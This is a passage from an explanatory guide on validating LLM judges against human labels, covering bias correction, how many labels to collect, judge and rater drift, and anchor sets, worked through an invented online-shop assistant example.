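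The sample has to come from the batch itself. If the staff used their March labels, the estimate with *w* = 1 would be 80 + (86 − 80) = 86%, which leaves the judge's figure uncorrected. The judge's 12 wrongful failures and 12 wrongful passes happened to cancel out in March, but its errors don't cancel out in April. Simulations by Lee and colleagues confirm that prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the share of acceptable outputs differs between the labelled set and the batch, while the error-rate correction stays accurate as long as the error rates hold. The shop should use the error-rate correction when it has only old labels and prediction-powered inference when it has new ones.

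Arawjo argues that teams should correct judge scores no matter how well the judge agrees with people. In his simulations of yes/no grading, a biased judge with a kappa of 0.81 could still produce a statistically significant difference in about 37% of comparisons between equally good systems, whereas a sound test would do so in 5%.

He also constructs an example of the reverse, in which a real improvement disappears from the judge's scores. A student has an LLM judge score feedback written by two versions of an interview coach, one of which writes more plainly and briefly. The judge is biased towards longer text and scores the plain version 0.08 points lower on a 25-point scale. Its agreement with the student's own labels is high, at 0.83 by intraclass correlation, so the student has no obvious reason to doubt it. The student can correct the scores without knowing about the bias. Doing so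 with 15 labels for each version puts the plain one ahead by 1.43 points, close to the 1.5 built into the data.

### When labels alone do better

With 200 new labels from April, the staff could also ignore the judge and report the share they accepted. If the true share is 89.6%, their estimate would usually be within about 4.2 points of it. If they instead used the same labels only to measure the judge's error rates, and then used those rates to correct the judge's figure of 86%, the margin would be about 6.9 points. The correction is less precise because it ignores the direct evidence the labels provide about the assistant.

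Lee and colleagues work out when the correction needs fewer human labels than human grading alone, assuming that grading with the judge costs nothing. If the judge passes correct outputs and catches flawed ones at the same rate, that rate must exceed about 85% for the correction to help. Just above 85%, it helps only if about half the outputs are acceptable. At 90%, it helps when between 17% and 83% are acceptable. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark in which users choose between two responses, met the condition, but even GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

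Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight models judge each other's answers to difficult multiple-choice questions. Using a judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of the 56 pairings, and in none on a second benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using its judgments would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. Its accuracy was high largely because GPT-5.5's answers were usually right, and it didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones well enough to reduce the labelling.

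Prediction-powered inference is safer because it starts from the human labels and gives a poor judge less weight, but it still may not be worth the effort. Arawjo finds worthwhile savings once the squared correlation between judge and human verdicts reaches about 0.4 (a kappa of about 0.6 for yes/no verdicts), and recommends dropping the judge below 0.2. He also advises labelling everything by hand if the batch is small enough or if people often disagree about what is acceptable. The squared correlation in the shop's March sample is 0.39, so the judge is just about worth using.

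### How many labels to collect

To correct an average score, Arawjo suggests at least 30 labels for each system in a comparison, and his software doesn't report corrected results with fewer than 15. Measuring the share of flawed answers the judge catches takes far more labels, because 30 answers from a batch like March's would include only about six flawed ones. To estimate a share of 70% to within 10 points, the shop would need about 81 flawed answers, which means labelling roughly 400 randomly sampled answers if a fifth are flawed.

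For an average or a pass rate, Kim starts from the number of labels that people would need without a judge, *n**. If the judge grades *N* outputs and *R*² is the squared correlation between its ratings and people's, her formula rearranges to

labels needed = *N*(1 − *R*²) / (*N*/*n** − *R*²).

In her example, a study would need 200 labels without a judge. With a judge that has an *R*² of 0.7 and grades 2,000 outputs, it would need 65. The shop's judge has an *R*² of 0.39, so the shop would need 127. Having the judge grade more answers couldn't reduce this below 122, the minimum given by *n**(1 − *R*²). The shop also has to estimate *R*² from a pilot sample before it can use the formula, and if the estimate is too high, it will collect too few labels.

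Stratified sampling can save a few more labels. The staff divide the answers into groups, such as questions about returns and questions about delivery, and sample from each. Kim describes two groups of 500 outputs, with a judge *R*² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. Labelling 94 outputs, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second, gives the same precision as 200 labels without a judge. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101. The saving reaches about 13% when the judge is much better on one group than the other, but is only around 2% when the difference is moderate.

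Splitting the sample into groups can make the estimate less accurate if the labels are badly divided among them. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by how confident the model said it was, then simulated audits of 200 labels. Taking the same number from every group gave a typical error of 4.6 percentage points, because the model was highly confident about most answers and too many labels went to the small groups. Sampling each group in proportion to its size cut the error to 2.5 points, slightly better than the 2.8 expected from a simple random sample. However the shop splits its sample, it has to weight each group by its size when it combines the results.

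The staff may also want to stop labelling as soon as the answer is clear. If they recalculate an ordinary 95% interval after every 20 labels and stop when they like the result, the interval will miss the true value more than 5% of the time. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses intervals that stay valid however often they are checked. The method starts with human labels for about 30 randomly chosen outputs. It then selects more of the outputs whose human label is hard to predict, while giving every output some chance of selection. It weights the labels to correct for this uneven sampling.

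On Chatbot Arena, this method needed about 870 labels to reach an interval 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative. But being able to stop at any time requires many more labels. A team that fixes its sample size in advance needs at most about 385 human labels for an ordinary 95% interval of that width, without using a judge. The shop should therefore choose a sample size in advance and keep to it, unless it has a real reason to monitor results as they arrive.

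Adding more LLM judges is a poor substitute for adding human labels. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared the answers of 32 models with the spread of human answers on three language tasks where people often disagree. The whole panel matched that spread about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would. The models made many of the same mistakes, and by extrapolation, even an unlimited number of similar judges would match the spread no better than four people.

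### What published comparisons found

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, compared LLM judges with experts on four tasks. The experts scored 235 school essays, 48 biology answers, 70 records of AI agents doing a biology task and 596 responses to harmful requests. When GPT-4.1 received the whole rubric in one prompt, its scores differed from the experts' by an average of 4% to 13% of the scale, depending on the task. On the agent records and the harmful requests, judges prompted this way had errors 9 to 25 percentage points lower than weaker baseline judges did.

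GPT-4.1 also did better than three non-experts on the essays. Its average error on the biology answers was smaller than that of three other non-experts, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers allowed for differences between graders. More elaborate methods usually did worse. Splitting the rubric into weighted subcriteria raised GPT-4.1's error on the harmful requests from 10% to 24%. A model had written those subcriteria and the researchers had tuned their weights on synthetic examples, so the result is weak evidence about how well a few checks that people wrote from a specification would work.

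An average error also doesn't show how serious each mistake is, which is what the shop most needs to know. An error of 10% on the harmful requests could mean many slightly wrong scores or a smaller number of dangerous responses that the judge scored as safe.

Safety evaluations more often report agreement on categories. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests for undesirable patterns in how AI systems treat users, had six people label 90 responses, with two labels per response. The judge agreed with the people 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), nearly as often as the people agreed with each other (88.9%, kappa 0.76). These figures don't separate missed violations from false alarms.

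Even when a paper reports those errors separately, readers need to check what each percentage is out of. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) had two safety experts label a stratified random sample of 270 responses to harmful requests, and the judge matched their labels on 234. The paper gives the judge's false negative rate as 9.6% and concludes that it misses 1 in 10 violations. But that 9.6% is the 26 missed violations divided by all 270 responses, including the safe ones. The paper also reports that 94.4% of the responses the judge called unsafe were unsafe, which implies about 195 violations in the sample, so the judge missed about 13% of them. The reported false positive rate of 3.7% is also out of all 270 responses, and the judge wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones.

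Overall agreement can also hide a category that the judge usually mislabels. For *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), one person labelled 105 responses by how the model had handled the request, and the automated labels matched 72 of them. They matched 35 of the 38 responses the person labelled as compliance and 18 of the 21 labelled as refusals, but only 5 of the 27 labelled as safe help. The automated labels are therefore unreliable for measuring how often models offer safe help.

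A judge can agree well with humans overall but poorly on individual criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) took the majority vote of three judges on responses to users showing signs of psychosis. The vote's kappa with the human consensus was 0.74 overall, but it ranged from 0.34 for whether the response embellished what the user had said to 0.97 for whether it failed to refer the user to help.

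## What agreement with humans leaves unconfirmed, and when to check again

Agreement with a reference is often the only evidence that a model's labels measure what they should. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) reviewed 2,143 papers from leading journals and found 50 tasks in which researchers had used an LLM to measure a social concept. The researchers compared the results with a reference, usually human labels, in 39 of the tasks and reported no validation in 8. In 29 of the tasks, they never defined the concept beyond a word or short phrase, so there was no specification to check the labels against. The shop does have a specification, but high agreement with its staff would still leave several kinds of error undetected.

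### Failures too rare for the sample

If 1% of answers contain a particular failure, a random sample of 50 will miss it about 60% of the time (0.99^50). Drawing the 50 from a bigger batch hardly changes this. In one study that Desai and colleagues reviewed, the researchers checked labels on 68,000 posts against a human-labelled sample of 50. A category covering 1% of those posts would have about 680 members, and the sample would probably include none of them.

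Finding no failures is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the staff label *n* random answers and find none, the highest failure rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

For 60 clean answers, the limit is 4.9%, or nearly 100 failures in a batch of 2,000. The staff would need 299 clean answers to lower it to 1%.

Finding a failure takes less work if the staff look where it is likely to be. If 2% of the shop's answers are about returning opened goods, a random sample of 200 will contain about four of them. The whole batch contains only about 40, so the staff could label them all. They should report these separately from the random sample, which they still need for the overall rates. But searching by topic finds only the failures that somebody has thought of.

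### Outputs unlike the labelled ones

Agreement on one kind of output may not carry over to another. *When Rubrics Backfire* reports rubric edits that preserved benchmark performance but lowered accuracy on other kinds of material by up to 27.9%.

A change of judge can have equally uneven effects. Zhang and Yang found that the Mistral judge, which gave 93% of research proposals the same score, could still tell good work from bad on a code-review task. When they replaced Gemma 3 with Gemma 4, the new judge was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. The average shift was only 0.11, which hid most of the change.

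A judge can lose agreement with people even when neither it nor its rubric changes. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, point out that this can happen just because users start asking different things. Suppose the shop starts selling gift cards in May. None of the answers it labelled in March is about gift cards, so the March error rates don't show how well the judge grades such answers. The staff should label some as soon as they appear, and report agreement separately for each kind of question.

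### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Suppose the judge fails the earbuds answer because it doesn't tell the customer to enclose a receipt. The staff also fail it, but for ignoring the hygiene rule. The verdicts match, so the answer counts as a flaw the judge caught. If the assistant's next version mentions the receipt but still ignores the hygiene rule, the judge will pass it.

Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, argues that agreement with people shows that a model codes text reliably, but not that it measures the intended concept. People and models may rely on the same misleading cue. Pita describes a study in which ChatGPT and human raters read speed-dating transcripts and scored the daters' attraction to each other. The model's scores correlated with the humans' at 0.21 to 0.35, but both correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details.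 Both treated negation as a sign of rejection, although it weakly predicted attraction in these conversations. The raters were predicting an outcome, not applying a rubric, so the study shows that shared errors happen but not how common they are in grading.

Pita's remedy is to split a concept into yes/no questions, have the model quote the passage behind each answer, and combine the answers by a stated rule. The shop's rubric already has the questions and the rule. Adding quotations would show the staff which line the judge relied on, but not whether it was the right one. The paper describes the method but leaves a full demonstration to later work.

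Netflix measures whether its LLM judges fail messages for the right reasons. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes these judges, which check short messages about why the service recommended a title. Human raters write a reason whenever they fail a message, and the team calculates the share of these messages that the judge also failed for the same reason. A second model compares the reasons, and on 300 pairs it matched trained raters' decisions 98.6% of the time.

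The reasons also helped Netflix improve its rubrics. On one of three criteria, revising the rubric using only pass/fail labels brought almost no gain, but using the reasons as well helped the judge catch more bad messages.

The shop doesn't need a second model, because its labellers answer each check and also give an overall verdict. In March the judge caught 28 of 40 flawed answers. If it failed 6 of those 28 only on checks that the labellers marked as met, it caught 22 of 40 for the right reason, or 55% instead of 70%.

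### Faults in the definition or the labels

When the judge and the staff keep disagreeing about the same kind of answer, the judge may not be at fault. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) audit the codebooks researchers use to label text. They identify the categories with the most errors, read five to ten documents for each pattern of error, and sort the patterns into four causes. The examples below apply these causes to the shop.

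| Cause | How to recognise it | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | The written rule clearly supports the human label | The judge accepts a wrong refund amount | Improve the judge or its prompt |
| Faulty written rule | The rule is vague or contradictory, but the intended meaning is clear | Check 3 counts photographing the parcel as an invented step | Rewrite the check |
| Faulty human label | The rule clearly supports the model, or people labelled similar cases differently | The staff passed the heated blanket and failed the earbuds for the same inference | Correct the labels |
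| Missing decision | The existing definition doesn't settle the case | An answer relies on a document that is out of date | Ask the people responsible for the specification |

Tai and Li audited two codebooks, including the one on violence in Pakistan. Llama 3.3 70B labelled only 42% of the events in the "Other" category correctly and called 30% of them assassinations. Part of the problem was a note in the codebook that allowed the label "assassination" for any body found with bullet wounds, even if nothing suggested that the killer had singled out the victim. Tai and Li rewrote that note and the vague definition of "Other". On new documents, the F1 score for "Other", which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.43 to 0.54.

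They left another weak category alone because its human labels were inconsistent. Near-identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses had different labels, so no wording could have matched them all.

A revision may also help only one model. In the other codebook, on politicians' statements about European summits, a change based on Gemma's errors improved Gemma's score for the category concerned but lowered Llama's. Tai and Li caution that a higher score shows only that the new text brings the model's labels closer to the human ones, not that the definition is right.

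The summit codebook shows how much of a standard can remain unwritten. After several rounds of training and discussion, the original coders' chance-corrected agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.78. Independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. The shop can test for unwritten rules by giving the specification and 50 answers to someone who has never labelled with the team. If the newcomer agrees with the regular labellers much less than they agree with each other, the regular labellers are using rules that the specification doesn't contain.

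### Labellers who move with the outputs

Unwritten rules can change without anyone noticing. Someone who reads the assistant's answers every week may stop objecting to a habit that bothered them at first. Unlike people who revise their criteria while grading, they may not know their standard has changed. If the shop then revises the rubric to fit their newer labels, the judge's grades will shift in the same way, and agreement will stay high even though neither the reviewer nor the judge still follows the specification.

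Exam organisations call this rater drift. ETS, which runs the GRE, defines it in *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) as a change over time in raters' implicit standards. In *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, Hoskens and Wilson followed essay raters over five successive periods and found that their severity drifted towards the mean. Labellers may therefore come to agree more with each other without becoming more accurate.

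The effect can be small. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes research published in 2019 in which essay scoring became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. Together, these changes moved students' results by less than one point on scales with hundreds of points. But large exam programmes train and closely monitor their raters, who read essays by many different students. The shop's staff might drift more because they have less supervision and see the habits of one model over and over, though these exam studies can't show whether they do.

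ETS describes two ways to detect drift. The first is to mix pre-scored responses into a rater's normal work. In one example, about every 20th response already has a score that several experts agreed on. This quickly exposes a rater who has drifted from those scores.

The other is to have today's raters mark old responses again. In the same example, the programme does this once a year with 2,000 responses from the previous three years, mixed with current ones so that raters can't tell which are old. It groups the old responses by their original score and investigates any group whose new average differs from that score by more than 0.25 points on a five-point scale. ETS also recommends reviewing the agreed scores, since some turn out to be wrong or out of date.

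Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) explain in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* that the choice of old responses to rescore can make stable raters look as if they have drifted. Suppose the shop's staff apply the same standard as before, but some answers are borderline, so on a second reading they reverse 5% of "acceptable" labels and 20% of "flawed" ones. In a set of 80 acceptable and 20 flawed answers, four labels change in each direction and the pass rate stays at 80%. In a set with 50 of each, two or three acceptable answers become flawed and ten flawed ones become acceptable. The pass rate rises from 50% to about 57%, and the staff seem to have become more lenient.

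Donoghue and Sgammato avoid this by comparing responses that had the same original score and using a second set of scores from the original occasion as the baseline. The shop can do the same by having a second person label the old answers at the start, then counting reversals separately for answers originally labeled acceptable and those originally labeled flawed.

### Building an anchor set

An anchor set lets the shop check the judge and the labellers on the same old answers. Li (2026) explains in *Who Drifted* why this works for the judge. A new version of the assistant can't alter answers that already exist, so if the judge's verdicts on them change by more than its usual noise, the judge must have changed.

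Li tested this by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through simulated streams of outputs. The new judge raised average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors, regraded often, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors, regraded less often, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

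A small anchor set can also lead a team to blame the product for a change in the judge. When Li simulated a larger change that made the judge harsher, the monitor with 50 anchors reacted so slowly that it flagged the product as the cause of the drop in scores in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset.

Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. When nothing had changed, an ordinary 5% test repeated after every new observation gave a false alarm in 75% of the streams on one dataset and 67% on the other. Li's method avoids this. Quarterly checks carry a smaller risk. Four independent tests at the 5% level have about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The shop should decide in advance how large a change it will investigate, and label more answers before acting on a borderline result.

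The set needs plenty of flawed answers, including rare kinds of flaw, even if few live answers are flawed. For this reason, Kong and colleagues started with a benchmark of about 900 messages, 54% of them failures. During tests they also add about 300 newly labelled messages each week to keep the benchmark current. But a set that keeps changing can't serve as an anchor set, so a team that wants both a current benchmark and an anchor set should keep the original items separate and not use them to revise the rubric.

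Anchors can show that a judge's scoring has changed, but not how much it has changed on current outputs. When Zhang and Yang replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the two judges put 12.5% of the anchors on opposite sides of the cut-off, compared with 33% of a larger pool of proposals.

### When to check

Teams can recheck a judge on a fixed schedule or when they see signs of trouble. Kleinkop and colleagues tried both with a judge that evaluates shopping chatbots and found that no timing worked best in every setting. Their method for detecting trouble relied on a human score for every conversation turn. The shop has no comparable scores, so it needs to check on a fixed schedule.

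The shop should also check after any change that could affect the grading. One of ETS's example programmes normally reviews its raters monthly, but more often after adding many new raters or when the test-takers change substantially. The shop's schedule might look like this.

| Occasion | Judge grades the anchors | Staff label |
|---|---|---|
| Every quarter | With the current rubric | 200 fresh answers and 60 anchors, mixed together |
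| Before a new judge version | With the old and new versions | Fresh answers on which the two versions disagree, and some on which they agree |
| New version of the assistant | Not needed | 200 fresh answers |
| Rubric change | With the old and new rubrics | Fresh answers, if the change was not already tested on some |
| Specification change | After the staff have settled the anchors' labels again | All anchors affected by the change, and 200 fresh answers |

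Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 judge calls before any switch to a new version. First, if the new judge gives most outputs the same score, or barely separates good ones from flawed ones, the team shouldn't use it. Next, if the new judge ranks the outputs differently from the old one by more than its normal noise, the team should rescore everything or keep the old judge. Finally, if the new judge has only become stricter or more lenient overall, the team can adjust the scores. A pass/fail judge has no ranking to compare, so the team should look at which verdicts changed and in which direction. The team should also repeat the reversal and definition tests.

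### Reading the results

The table below assumes that the rubric and specification haven't changed since the last check.

| Judge's verdicts on anchors | Staff's new labels on anchors | Agreement on fresh answers | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Stay the same | Often falls | The judge moved | Return to the old version, or measure the new one's error rates |
| Stay the same | Stay the same | Falls | The outputs changed | Read the disagreements and sort them by cause |
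| Stay the same | Change | Rises or falls | The people moved | Ask someone responsible for the specification to rule on the changed labels |
| Stay the same | Stay the same | Stays the same | No sign of drift | Have a newcomer label some answers, since old shared errors would not show |

More than one thing can change between checks. In an invented example, the shop builds an anchor set of 200 answers, 120 acceptable and 80 flawed, at the end of March and checks again at the end of June. The judge and rubric haven't changed, but the shop released a new version of the assistant in April.

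| Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors on which the judge's verdict changed | 5 of 200, between two runs on one day | 6 of 200, compared with March |
| Acceptable anchors that staff labelled flawed | 2 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Flawed anchors that staff labelled acceptable | 3 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Agreement between judge and staff on fresh answers | 88% | 90% |

The judge is stable, since its six changed verdicts are about as many as repeated runs produce. But the staff now accept ten of the flawed anchors: the three they accepted in March and seven more. If those seven reversals were random, the chance of them all going the same way would be under 2%. A team that looked only at agreement would miss this change and conclude that the grading had slightly improved.

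Six of the seven answers promise a refund in "a week" where the documents give seven working days. The new assistant uses this phrase often, and the staff have stopped noticing it. It appears in 12 of the 200 fresh answers from June and 2 of the 200 from March. The staff accepted all 12, and the judge passed 10 of them. The returns manager, who hasn't been reading the answers, rules that the phrase is a flaw because a customer may count on the money days before it arrives.

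| June's fresh answers | With the staff's labels | After the manager's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 180 of 200 (90%) | 168 of 200 (84%) |
| Correct passed | 167 of 180 (93%) | 157 of 168 (93%) |
| Flawed caught | 13 of 20 (65%) | 15 of 32 (47%) |
| Agreement | 90% | 86% |

Both the people and the outputs changed. The judge had probably always been weak on this kind of error, but the error was rare until April. It caught 65% of the other 20 flawed answers, close to March's 70%.

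The staff correct the 12 labels and recheck every refund answer they have accepted since April. They also add a boundary case to check 2, stating that "a week" doesn't agree with seven working days. Because this creates a new version of the rubric, the judge grades the anchors with both the old and new versions, and the staff label some fresh refund answers to test the new wording. The comparison excludes the six anchors that helped prompt the change.

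If the manager had decided that "a week" was close enough, the shop would have needed to amend the specification and settle those anchors' labels again. It would also have had to relabel the March answers that use the phrase before comparing the two quarters.
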